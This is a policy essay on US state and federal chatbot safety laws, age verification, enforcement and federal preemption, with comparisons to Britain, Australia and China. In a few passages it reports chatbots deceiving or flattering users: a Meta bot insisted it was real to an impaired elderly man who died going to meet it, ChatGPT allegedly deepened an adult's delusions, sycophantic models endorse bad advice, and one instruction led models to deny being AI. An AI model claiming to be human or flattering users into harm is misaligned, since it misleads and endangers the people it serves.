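American courts let states protect children in ways they would not allow for adults, which helps explain why many of the strictest chatbot rules cover only users under 18. But the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide was 60, and Suzanne Adams's son was an adult when ChatGPT allegedly intensified his delusions. Legislators have to decide whether adults need the same protection, and whether it would respect or override their choices.

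### The case for stopping at 18

Children are worse than adults at judging risks. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) notes that the ability to understand long-term consequences generally doesn't fully develop until age 15 or 16, and that some children may confuse fiction with real life. The law already reflects this. Minors can cancel most contracts, and in 1968 the Supreme Court let New York ban the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults were free to buy.

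Adults are allowed to climb mountains, box and drink too much, and whom they talk to is also their own business. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their AI companions and understood how they worked. A law that forbade these companions to express affection would take away what the women wanted from them. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) adds that companions let people explore sides of their personality they may not be comfortable showing openly.

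### Why age is a poor guide

Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection. An adult having a psychotic episode may be far worse at judging what a chatbot writes than a healthy 16-year-old, and may have no parent or teacher nearby to notice.

Older people can be vulnerable too. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. The chat had a label stating that the messages were AI-generated, but the label alone didn't protect him. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human might have protected him, but only if it covered adults.

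### False beliefs and informed choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only might fall, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

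Pulling back a man who doesn't know he is in danger helps him do what he already wants. Stopping a climber who knows the danger overrides the climber's own judgement, which needs a much stronger justification. A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the person would carry on after learning the truth. The Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI" did carry on, whereas Wongbandue would presumably have stayed at home if he had known the truth.

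By this test, a ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be human, or to hold a professional licence, should protect adults as well as minors. It overrides no informed choice, because anyone who wants to talk to a machine still can. Deception undermines an adult's choice, so people who dislike paternalism have as much reason as anyone to support the ban, provided it allows role-play that users knowingly request.

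Legislators who ban chatbots from deceiving adults have to decide which false beliefs the ban should cover. Many people who know that a companion is software still feel that it cares about them. If legislators treated that feeling as a mistake to correct, they would end up banning romantic companions for adults. For adults, it is safer to ban only deception about plain facts that affect what they do, such as whether the speaker is human or has a licence.

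Rules on dangerous advice need to distinguish false advice from accurate information about risky activities. An adult who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice believes the dose is safe, so preventing the error protects them from a false belief. But an adult who asks about the risks of a long fast and gets an accurate answer can make an informed decision. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the fast, they may attempt it knowing less.

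An adult in a suicidal crisis may have no false beliefs about the chatbot or the suicide method, so the reason to intervene is Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly. Many crises pass, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. In psychosis, false beliefs and impaired judgement usually occur together. But a grieving widow who asks a chatbot to write like her late husband may be very sad without being confused. Signs of danger in the conversation are therefore a better reason to intervene with an adult than membership of a vulnerable group, and crisis protocols already respond to such signs in users of all ages.

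### New York's twelve features

New York's new law for minors is S9051B. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall into roughly three groups.

| Concern | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about the chatbot | Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
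| Attachment | Imply a personal, professional or authority relationship; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions unprompted; use health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies |
| Danger | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement ahead of safety; produce sexually explicit content |

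The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its replies, including general-purpose assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer-service chatbots and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

The attachment rules suit children much better than adults, and even for children some are too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the same think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts, the law may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

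The memory rule could also stop a chatbot from connecting a user's remarks about suicide on different days. Providers must still follow a crisis protocol, because the new law leaves New York's earlier AI companion law in force, but the memory rule may make the danger harder to spot. The ban on seeming human extends to fictional characters, so a 17-year-old apparently couldn't rehearse *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot reading Romeo's part.

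Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The definition covers a feature that produces a forbidden reply "at any point" in an interaction, and taking reasonable measures is not a defence. The law therefore looks a lot like a ban on outputs, which usually pushes providers to refuse too much.

### Connecticut and California

Connecticut considered a test that would have been even harder to meet. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging, for example, self-harm, violence or disordered eating (DLA Piper, 2026). California's legislature had passed a similar test in 2025, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was sound, because providers can make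 harmful replies rare but can't eliminate them.

The final text of Connecticut's law doesn't contain this test, although Tobey and colleagues at DLA Piper describe it as part of the law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force from January 2027, instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" when a provider knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is under 18. The measures must prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, engaging in romance, or discouraging the user from seeking help. This requirement is much easier to meet than the test, perhaps too easy, since the standard will be low if the industry's safeguards are poor.

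The act also requires reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Tobey and colleagues credit only Washington with such a rule for adults, but Connecticut's wording is nearly identical to Washington's.

Some of Connecticut's protections for minors would suit adults too. The state bars companion chatbots from simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave, and from claiming that the minor must buy something to keep the relationship going. An adult who chooses an artificial girlfriend has not agreed to be pressured into spending money by her simulated distress. The state could ban that tactic for adults without banning romantic chatbots.

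California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, relies more on procedure. Providers must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). According to a California State Senate press release, only a parent can change certain default settings, including time limits and limits on the chatbot's long-term memory, and providers must notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Providers are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. A careful provider can therefore defend itself with evidence of its precautions, which it can't do in New York.

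### A federal ban and an all-ages bill

The proposed federal GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions altogether, which would avoid arguments about flattery and memory. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. Congress has not passed it. A ban is easier to understand than New York's list, but it would also keep minors from companions that are safe and require every adult who wanted one to prove their age.

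The model bill by Winters and colleagues instead "intentionally protects all users", and dozens of groups have endorsed it, including National Nurses United and the suicide-prevention charity SAVE. Users of every age would receive a notice that the chatbot isn't human, once before its first reply, then every hour and whenever they ask. The bill's ban on implying that a licensed professional is behind an answer also applies to everyone.

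Even this bill treats adults differently from minors on emotional dependence. Providers would have to assess the risk of dependence for all users and publish information about it, but they would have to disable risky features only for minors. An adult could therefore learn that a companion tends to make people dependent and use it anyway, which is how an informed choice should work. The same clause is harder to defend for features that create an unreasonable risk of death or a suicide attempt, because providers would have to disable those only for minors too. If an adult were harmed, the family would have to rely on the bill's liability rules.

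### How age assurance works

To tell minors from adults, a provider can ask for a date of birth, which costs nothing but stops only children who answer truthfully. It can check an identity document, which is more accurate but excludes adults who have none. It can also estimate age from a selfie or from how someone uses the service. OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. Users classified as minors get a restricted version, and adults who are misclassified can send a selfie to correct the mistake.

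California is adding an age signal from the user's device. Under a separate law, AB 1043, an operating system or app store tells an app which of four age brackets the user belongs to, and the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age (Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*). The signal reveals little about the user, but its accuracy depends on whoever set up the device, so a family tablet might report a father's age while his daughter is using it.

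Ambrose cites Yoti, a large company that estimates ages from faces, as reporting 99.3% accuracy for 13- to 17-year-olds. Such rates depend heavily on the cut-off, because software that lets through only people who look well over 18 will catch more teenagers but also stop more young adults.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are minors. With the cut-off at 18, the software might miss 15% of the minors (1,500) and wrongly stop 5% of the adults (4,500). Raising the cut-off to 25 might reduce the share of minors missed to 0.7% (70) but increase the share of adults stopped to 20% (18,000). Nearly two-thirds of the people stopped would then be adults. Every choice of cut-off involves this trade-off. Accuracy also varies with gender and region of birth, so some groups of adults would have to prove their age more often than others.

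Age checks put users' privacy at risk. Reason (2025) warns that collections of identity documents attract hackers, and in October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Reason also cites a rise of up to 1,400% in the use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, after Britain introduced age checks. The rise shows that many people will take extra steps to avoid a check, though it doesn't show how many of the new VPN users were children.

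Age checks carry more risk on chatbots because they could link a person's name to what that person has confided. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from researchers at New York University, raises the concern that such checks will discourage people from using chatbots at all. New York's law reduces the privacy risk by requiring providers to offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. For example, an outside company could examine a passport and tell the provider only that the user is an adult, though the user would still have to trust that company. Providers must also delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

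### What courts have decided about age checks

The Supreme Court made age checks much easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. It reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental.

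*Paxton* supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It offers much less support for New York's rules against opinions and emotional appeals, because minors have a right to hear most speech. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that a state can't create new categories of forbidden speech just for children. New York could answer that it is regulating product design, but a ban on opinions also restricts the product's content.

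In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that NetChoice had not shown that part of a California children's privacy law was likely to be unconstitutional on its face, meaning in general rather than only in particular cases (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)). That part requires online platforms to estimate the ages of child users. The decision rests on the evidence then before the court. A chatbot provider could still bring a narrower challenge, perhaps by showing that adults had stopped asking for help with depression when they had to prove their age. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York or Connecticut, which are in a different circuit.

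### How a rule for minors reaches adults

New York's law has two standards that affect users whose age the provider doesn't know. One defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be a minor, which seems to exempt everyone else. The other forbids the twelve features unless the provider has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. The Business Council (2026), an employers' group that objected to an earlier version, called these standards conflicting and pointed out that the second subjects all users, including adults, to an age check.

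The table shows how different laws and bills would treat a 45-year-old widow in Buffalo who talks to a chatbot about her husband's death and refuses to show her face or passport to a technology company. It includes the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal proposal that Senator Curtis (2026) has summarised.

| Law or bill | How it treats a user who hasn't proved her age | What the widow gets |
|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | As a minor, for the twelve features | A chatbot that can't use what she told it yesterday about her husband |
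| Connecticut's act | As an adult, unless the provider has reason to believe otherwise | The adult version |
| California's SB 1119 | According to the age signal from her device | The adult version, if the device reports her age correctly |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Barred from companions until she verifies her age | No companion |
| SAFE KIDS Act (proposed) | As a child | The child's version |
| Model bill | As an adult, unless the provider should know otherwise | The adult version, with hourly notices |

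Connecticut's approach is better for the widow, but it also gives the adult version to a 14-year-old who enters a false birth year and writes nothing that suggests their age. The right default depends on the feature. Sexual content can seriously harm a child, and it is reasonable to ask adults to prove their age for it, so the law should treat an unknown user as a minor there. Making a chatbot forget what a bereaved person confided yesterday does little to protect children, so for memory it makes more sense to treat an unknown user as an adult. Georgia's law partly follows this approach. According to Tobey and colleagues, it requires age estimation only where that is proportionate to the risk of reaching sexually explicit features.

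Adults can also end up with children's rules when a provider finds running two versions too much trouble. FPF's *SB 5 in Five* says Connecticut's hourly notice for minors could become the default for everyone. A law can lead to age checks without mentioning them. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that duties that depend on knowing who is a minor push companies to find out everyone's age. A rule that protects all users avoids this problem, since a provider doesn't need to know someone's age to stop its chatbot from claiming to be human.

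### ITIF's objections and the replies

Ambrose opposes requiring age checks for all users or banning all minors, and would instead have parents turn on a "child flag" when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and the widow in Buffalo could keep her chatbot as it is.

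But the flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, and those whose parents pay least attention may need protection most. Parents also may not know when to step in, since nearly two-thirds of the young people in McBain's survey who asked chatbots for advice when upset had told nobody. The flag would be a sensible minimum, and legislators could combine it with duties that don't depend on a parent, such as the crisis protocols that Ambrose also supports.

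*Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, proposes limiting New York's protections to children under 13, because a 16-year-old researching a school project needs different material from a 7-year-old. The comparison is fair, but the age limit is a poor remedy because it would exclude teenagers such as Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16. Separate rules for younger and older teenagers would meet the objection while still protecting the older ones, and California's four age brackets would make such rules possible.

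Ambrose also defends sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The report cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and argues that removing this quality would take away the reason many people use chatbots. That is a reasonable defence of adult choice when a chatbot praises a user's poem, but not when it gives bad advice, because users who prefer the flattering answer usually don't know that it is bad. People who want reassurance about chest pain, for example, want to survive more than they want to be reassured.

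"Sycophancy" is still a poor word to put in a statute. As Ambrose notes, one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them fawning. A legislature could instead require providers to test whether their chatbots endorse false medical claims or delusions to please the user, and to fix the ones that do. That rule would need no age check and would still allow chatbots to compliment adults.

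## Which chatbots are covered, who enforces the law and whose law prevails

Even a rule that protects people of all ages doesn't help someone whose chatbot falls outside the law's definition. The same language model can simulate a girlfriend in one app, mark homework in another and track parcels in a third, so legislators have to define the chatbots that worry them by type of product or use rather than by technology. A provider may then change its product just enough to fall outside the definition.

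### Companions, or every chatbot

Most of the twelve state companion-chatbot laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Tobey and colleagues list five broader laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, put only four states in the broadest group and leave out Connecticut. Small providers will also struggle to classify Connecticut's statute, since specialist lawyers disagree about it.

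The narrower laws also differ. New York's law covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers a chatbot that is capable of meeting a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. ChatGPT remembers its users and will discuss personal matters at length, but it mostly waits for the user to raise them, so OpenAI could argue that it falls outside New York's definition. That argument would be harder to make in California, where the definition depends on what the chatbot can do.

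In the Mental Health UK survey, two-thirds of the people who used a chatbot for their wellbeing used a general-purpose assistant, so a law limited to companion apps could leave out most of the conversations its sponsors meant to cover.

Broad wording has a drawback too, because it can require a museum-guide or recipe chatbot to have a crisis protocol. Legislators could avoid this by making the duties depend on the product. Answering truthfully when a user asks "Are you human?" and showing a helpline number take little effort, so legislators could require them of nearly every chatbot and reserve timed reminders, audits and yearly reports for chatbots that people confide in.

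### Exemptions for business tools and games

All of the twelve laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or for narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game, according to Tobey and colleagues. People using an airline's help desk, for example, don't need a reminder every three hours that the chatbot has no feelings.

A chatbot's purpose doesn't limit what people tell it. An innkeeper in a fantasy game may be there to sell potions, but if a general-purpose model writes its lines, a lonely player can tell it about wanting to die and get a reply. California sensibly exempts a game character only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Calling the product a game isn't enough, because the provider has to build that limit into it.

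The table shows how the two kinds of definition would usually treat five products.

| Product | Law limited to companions | Law covering any simulated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic companion app | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with a memory | Open to dispute | Covered |
| Airline help desk | Exempt in most states | Exempt in most states |
| Game character that can discuss only the game | Exempt in most states | Exempt in most states |
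| Assistant built into a social network | Open to dispute | Covered, unless the law exempts chatbots inside other services |

The exemption in the last row would matter most, because some of the largest companies offer their chatbots inside products that people already use for other purposes.

### Google's part in the state bills

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. The bills closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have left out Meta and Google. They also narrowed victims' ability to sue, and several made it harder to show that a provider knew a user was a minor. Arizona's bill, for instance, protected only minors who held an account.

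Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a company representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called it a familiar method in which lobbyists provide the text and proxy groups make it appear to have local support.

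The resemblance suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote what. State legislators often copy each other's bills, and consumer groups also supply text, as they did for New Jersey's version of the model bill by Winters and colleagues. The objection to Google's involvement is really about the exemptions, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. There is no good reason to require a crisis protocol for a conversation about suicide in a separate app but not for the same conversation inside a search engine.

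Not every state kept the exemptions. Tobey and colleagues single out Hawaii's final law as having no exceptions for business tools or narrow functions.

Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Both groups worked on the state's two companion bills, though the money also covered many other bills. The legislature passed both companion bills, and the governor vetoed the stricter one.

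### Models on the user's own computer

Eichen and Leong explain that all twelve laws place the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of which company built the underlying model. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it on a laptop at home doesn't offer it to anyone, so there is no provider to add a notice, scan for signs of suicide or count referrals.

People who install a language model know what it is, so the missing notice hardly matters, but the missing crisis protocol may matter a great deal. Legislators could require developers to train these protections into a model before releasing it, and many users would never change them. But *RealityTest* found that a single instruction could make even the most honest models stop admitting to being AI, and the owner of a downloaded model can also retrain it.

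Some companies sell apps that run a ready-made companion chatbot on the user's own device. Such a company offers a chatbot to the public, and it could build a notice and a helpline number into the app without seeing any conversations. It couldn't send the state a yearly count of referrals unless the app reported back, which would take away the privacy many of its customers pay for. A sensible law would still require the helpline number but exempt the company from the count.

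When a scammer runs a local model to carry out romance scams, the victims have not installed anything and may not know they are talking to software. The law therefore has to apply to the person using the bot, as California's 2018 law does for sales and votes. According to MultiState, a later California bill, AB 410, proposed extending the disclosure requirement to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person.

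### Attorneys general, private suits and regulators

Who may enforce a law affects how seriously providers take it. Suppose a provider leaves out a required opening notice for a year, and 100,000 people in the state use its chatbot in that year.

Only the attorney general can act under New York's companion law, and the maximum penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, however many people the provider misled. That would bankrupt a start-up, but a very large company might spend more on a single advertising campaign. Georgia's formula, by contrast, can produce a penalty larger than any court would award. If a provider with 100,000 users acted knowingly and affected every user every day, $10,000 per user per day would come to $365 billion a year.

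Under California's first companion chatbot law, injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a provider had 100,000 users and one in a hundred could show an injury, it would owe at least $1 million, counting one violation per person. If each of those people had fifty conversations without a notice, and a court counted every conversation as a violation, the provider would owe at least $50 million. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes the law as the first state AI law with a private right of action and warns of serious litigation risk.

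In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the state's biometric privacy law each time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. A chatbot law could avoid this problem by including the same limit from the start.

Fixed damages encourage speculative suits, because a lawyer can multiply $1,000 by a large number of clients and offer to settle for less than the cost of a trial. They also make it possible to bring genuine claims that would otherwise be too small. For example, a user who spent six months confiding in a chatbot posing as a human may have been badly hurt but have no financial loss to prove. California's injury requirement should remove the weakest claims, though the parties will argue about whether embarrassment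 or a broken emotional attachment counts.

Attorneys general are less likely to bring weak cases, but they may also bring few strong ones. Their offices often lack staff and have to ask legislators for money, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer. Attorneys general can still put pressure on companies without suing. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 technology companies demanding that they test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings, according to Weaver and Cease's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity, By The Numbers*. Such a letter costs a state little, and a company that ignores it will look worse if it ends up in court.

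By writing rules, officials can tell providers what to do before anyone is hurt. Colorado's attorney general published the state's draft chatbot rules on 11 August 2026 and took formal comments until 26 October, according to Captain Compliance's *Colorado Releases Draft Rules for Automated Decision-Making and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The law and the rules are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, less than ten weeks after the comment period ends. The law firm Seyfarth warned companies in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft creates more work than the statutes suggest. That is a real burden, but providers can plan for the tests if they know which ones the state expects, rather than having to guess what "reasonable" means.

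Enforcement would probably work best if officials wrote the detailed rules and sued over widespread failures, while injured people sued over their own losses. Congress, however, has been moving away from private suits. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that senators removed the bill's private right of action in committee.

### What the president can and cannot override

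A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, so preemption normally starts with Congress, which has not acted. For a year the administration has tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up the task force against state AI laws, also withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous". The task force can't cancel a law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department first has to identify a law and refer it, and that nothing changes for companies until the Justice Department acts, which in practice means suing and winning.

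The Justice Department's task force plans to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A rule about chatbots offered to Californians is easier to defend than the pork ban.

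In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a state AI law would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. EPIC seems right that a policy statement alone can't preempt state law, since it gives the agency's reading of the law and doesn't bind a court.

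Lawsuits can push a state to weaken a law even without a ruling, though. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its broader AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits. That act was separate from Colorado's chatbot law, and legislators had other reasons to rewrite it, but the suits may make states with small legal budgets more cautious about regulating chatbots.

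The executive order also says that the federal legislation it calls for should not displace state laws on child safety. Under the administration's plans, rules for minors are therefore less likely to be displaced than rules like Washington State's, which also bar chatbots from deceiving adults.

### The bills in Congress

The House passed a package called the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117. According to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026), its chatbot provisions protect only minors. A chatbot could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would have to disclose, at the start of a session and whenever a minor asks, that it isn't a person. It would also have to provide crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the act, but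 a state could not sue a company while the commission had a case pending against it.

An earlier version of the House kids' online safety bill would have displaced state laws on the same subjects. The version the House passed keeps any state law that is more protective. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling," according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Senators who wanted a stronger duty of care declared the bill "dead" in their chamber, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026).

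The Senate has several bills of its own. In August its Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, which the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes as putting parents in charge. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to stop their chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts, and they would have to notify a parent with a linked account when they referred a teenager to crisis resources. The same day, the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may remember what minors say. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Senator Ted Cruz argued during the debate that parents should be able to choose a longer memory, for example for language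 learning.

The GUARD Act goes further than either. Besides banning AI companions for minors, it would make all chatbots verify their users' ages and allow prosecutions of companies that harm children, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026).

Other bills deal with AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft would not affect laws on companion chatbots, because it defines development as what happens before a model is deployed. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that the draft would also preserve common-law remedies, so lawsuits like the Raines' could continue.

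DLA Piper's conclusion is probably right, though a provider might challenge it. The cheapest way to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human is often to train the model differently, so a provider could argue that a law banning such claims regulates development. The state would answer that its law governs how the chatbot interacts with the public and leaves the method to the provider.

The two representatives' later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so a state's power to require yearly crisis reports about adult users might depend on whether a court thought the reports concerned OpenAI as a developer or as a deployer.

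| Measure | Effect on state chatbot laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | None unless the administration wins in court | In force for a year |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Doubtful | Still a proposal |
| KIDS Act | Would keep any state law that is more protective | Passed the House, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Would probably leave most of them alone | Not enacted, with a rewrite under way |
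| Senate draft on catastrophic risks | Would override state AI laws, but how many is unclear | Not enacted; no text published by mid-September |

The last of these comes from talks between Cruz and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The proposal mainly concerns the most advanced models and dangers such as biological weapons, but a loosely worded clause could also cover unrelated chatbot laws.

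Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, and Trahan has called for the FRONTIER Act not to override state laws that are more protective.

### Fifty rules or one

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. The laws do differ in what they cover. For example, according to the law firm ZwillGen, Georgia and Washington extend their self-harm rules to eating disorders, while Connecticut, Hawaii and Rhode Island extend theirs to violence against others.

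Most of this variation is manageable. Eichen and Leong find the laws "more alike than they are different", and a provider can address both eating disorders and violence in every state. Compliance is harder when one state forbids what another requires. Colorado's draft rules, for instance, call for providers to respond to recurring signs of crisis, while New York's memory rule for minors limits what a chatbot may use from earlier sessions. A provider may have to build separate versions for the two states and determine which state each child is in.

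Another objection to leaving chatbot regulation to the states is that it can be undemocratic. If providers find it simplest to follow the strictest law everywhere, legislators in Albany or Sacramento will decide how chatbots talk to people in Texas, who can't vote those legislators out. The fixed cost of reading a dozen statutes also falls hardest on small companies, since a three-person start-up can't hire lawyers in every state as OpenAI can.

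The case for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which rules work. No good trial has tested New York's three-hour reminder on lonely, long-term users. If Congress had made the reminder national in 2025, every companion user in the country would now get it, and researchers would have no state without it for comparison. Federal mistakes also last, since Congress is slow to revise its laws. It passed its main law on children's online privacy in 1998 and is still trying to update it. Weaver and Cease report that in November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

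But states can learn from one another only if somebody measures the results, and most of the laws don't require providers to publish enough information for that. The KIDS Act would at least require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

A federal floor would guarantee some protection in states that have done nothing and leave the others free to go further. It wouldn't give companies the single rule they want. It would also require courts to decide which of two rules protects people more, which is not always clear. Suppose a state banned timed reminders for fragile teenagers because the reminders might hurt them, and required a human to check in instead. People would disagree about whether that law was stronger or weaker than the KIDS Act, depending on whether they thought reminders help or do harm.

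Congress could ban chatbots nationwide from falsely claiming to be human or licensed, whether to adults or children. A uniform rule would sacrifice very little, because there isn't much left to learn from letting some states permit such claims. Less is known about which crisis protocols and limits on attachment work, so those are better left to the states for now.

### Britain, Australia and China

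Other countries rely more on national regulators. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But Parliament wrote the act mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the act covers sites where users make chatbots for others to talk to, and chatbots that search several websites. The act would therefore cover Character.AI's user-made psychiatrist, but largely not a private conversation with a general-purpose assistant that doesn't search the web.

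In February 2026 the British government promised to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. This may do less than it seems to about chatbots that encourage suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain only if someone intends it. Under the act, the intent that matters for content a bot produces is that of the person who controls the bot, and a provider whose model urges a user to die usually did not intend this. A duty written for chatbots would have to specify what the provider must prevent, regardless of intent. The act also has no general rule against a chatbot claiming to be human.

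Australia has rules that specifically cover companion chatbots. Industry associations draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers those that meet the legal standard and can then enforce them. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, by checking ages where necessary. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. This system lets people who know the products write rules quickly, and the regulator can reject a weak draft. The codes do little for adults because they cover age-restricted material.

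In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. Providers could not offer elderly users a service that imitates the users' relatives.

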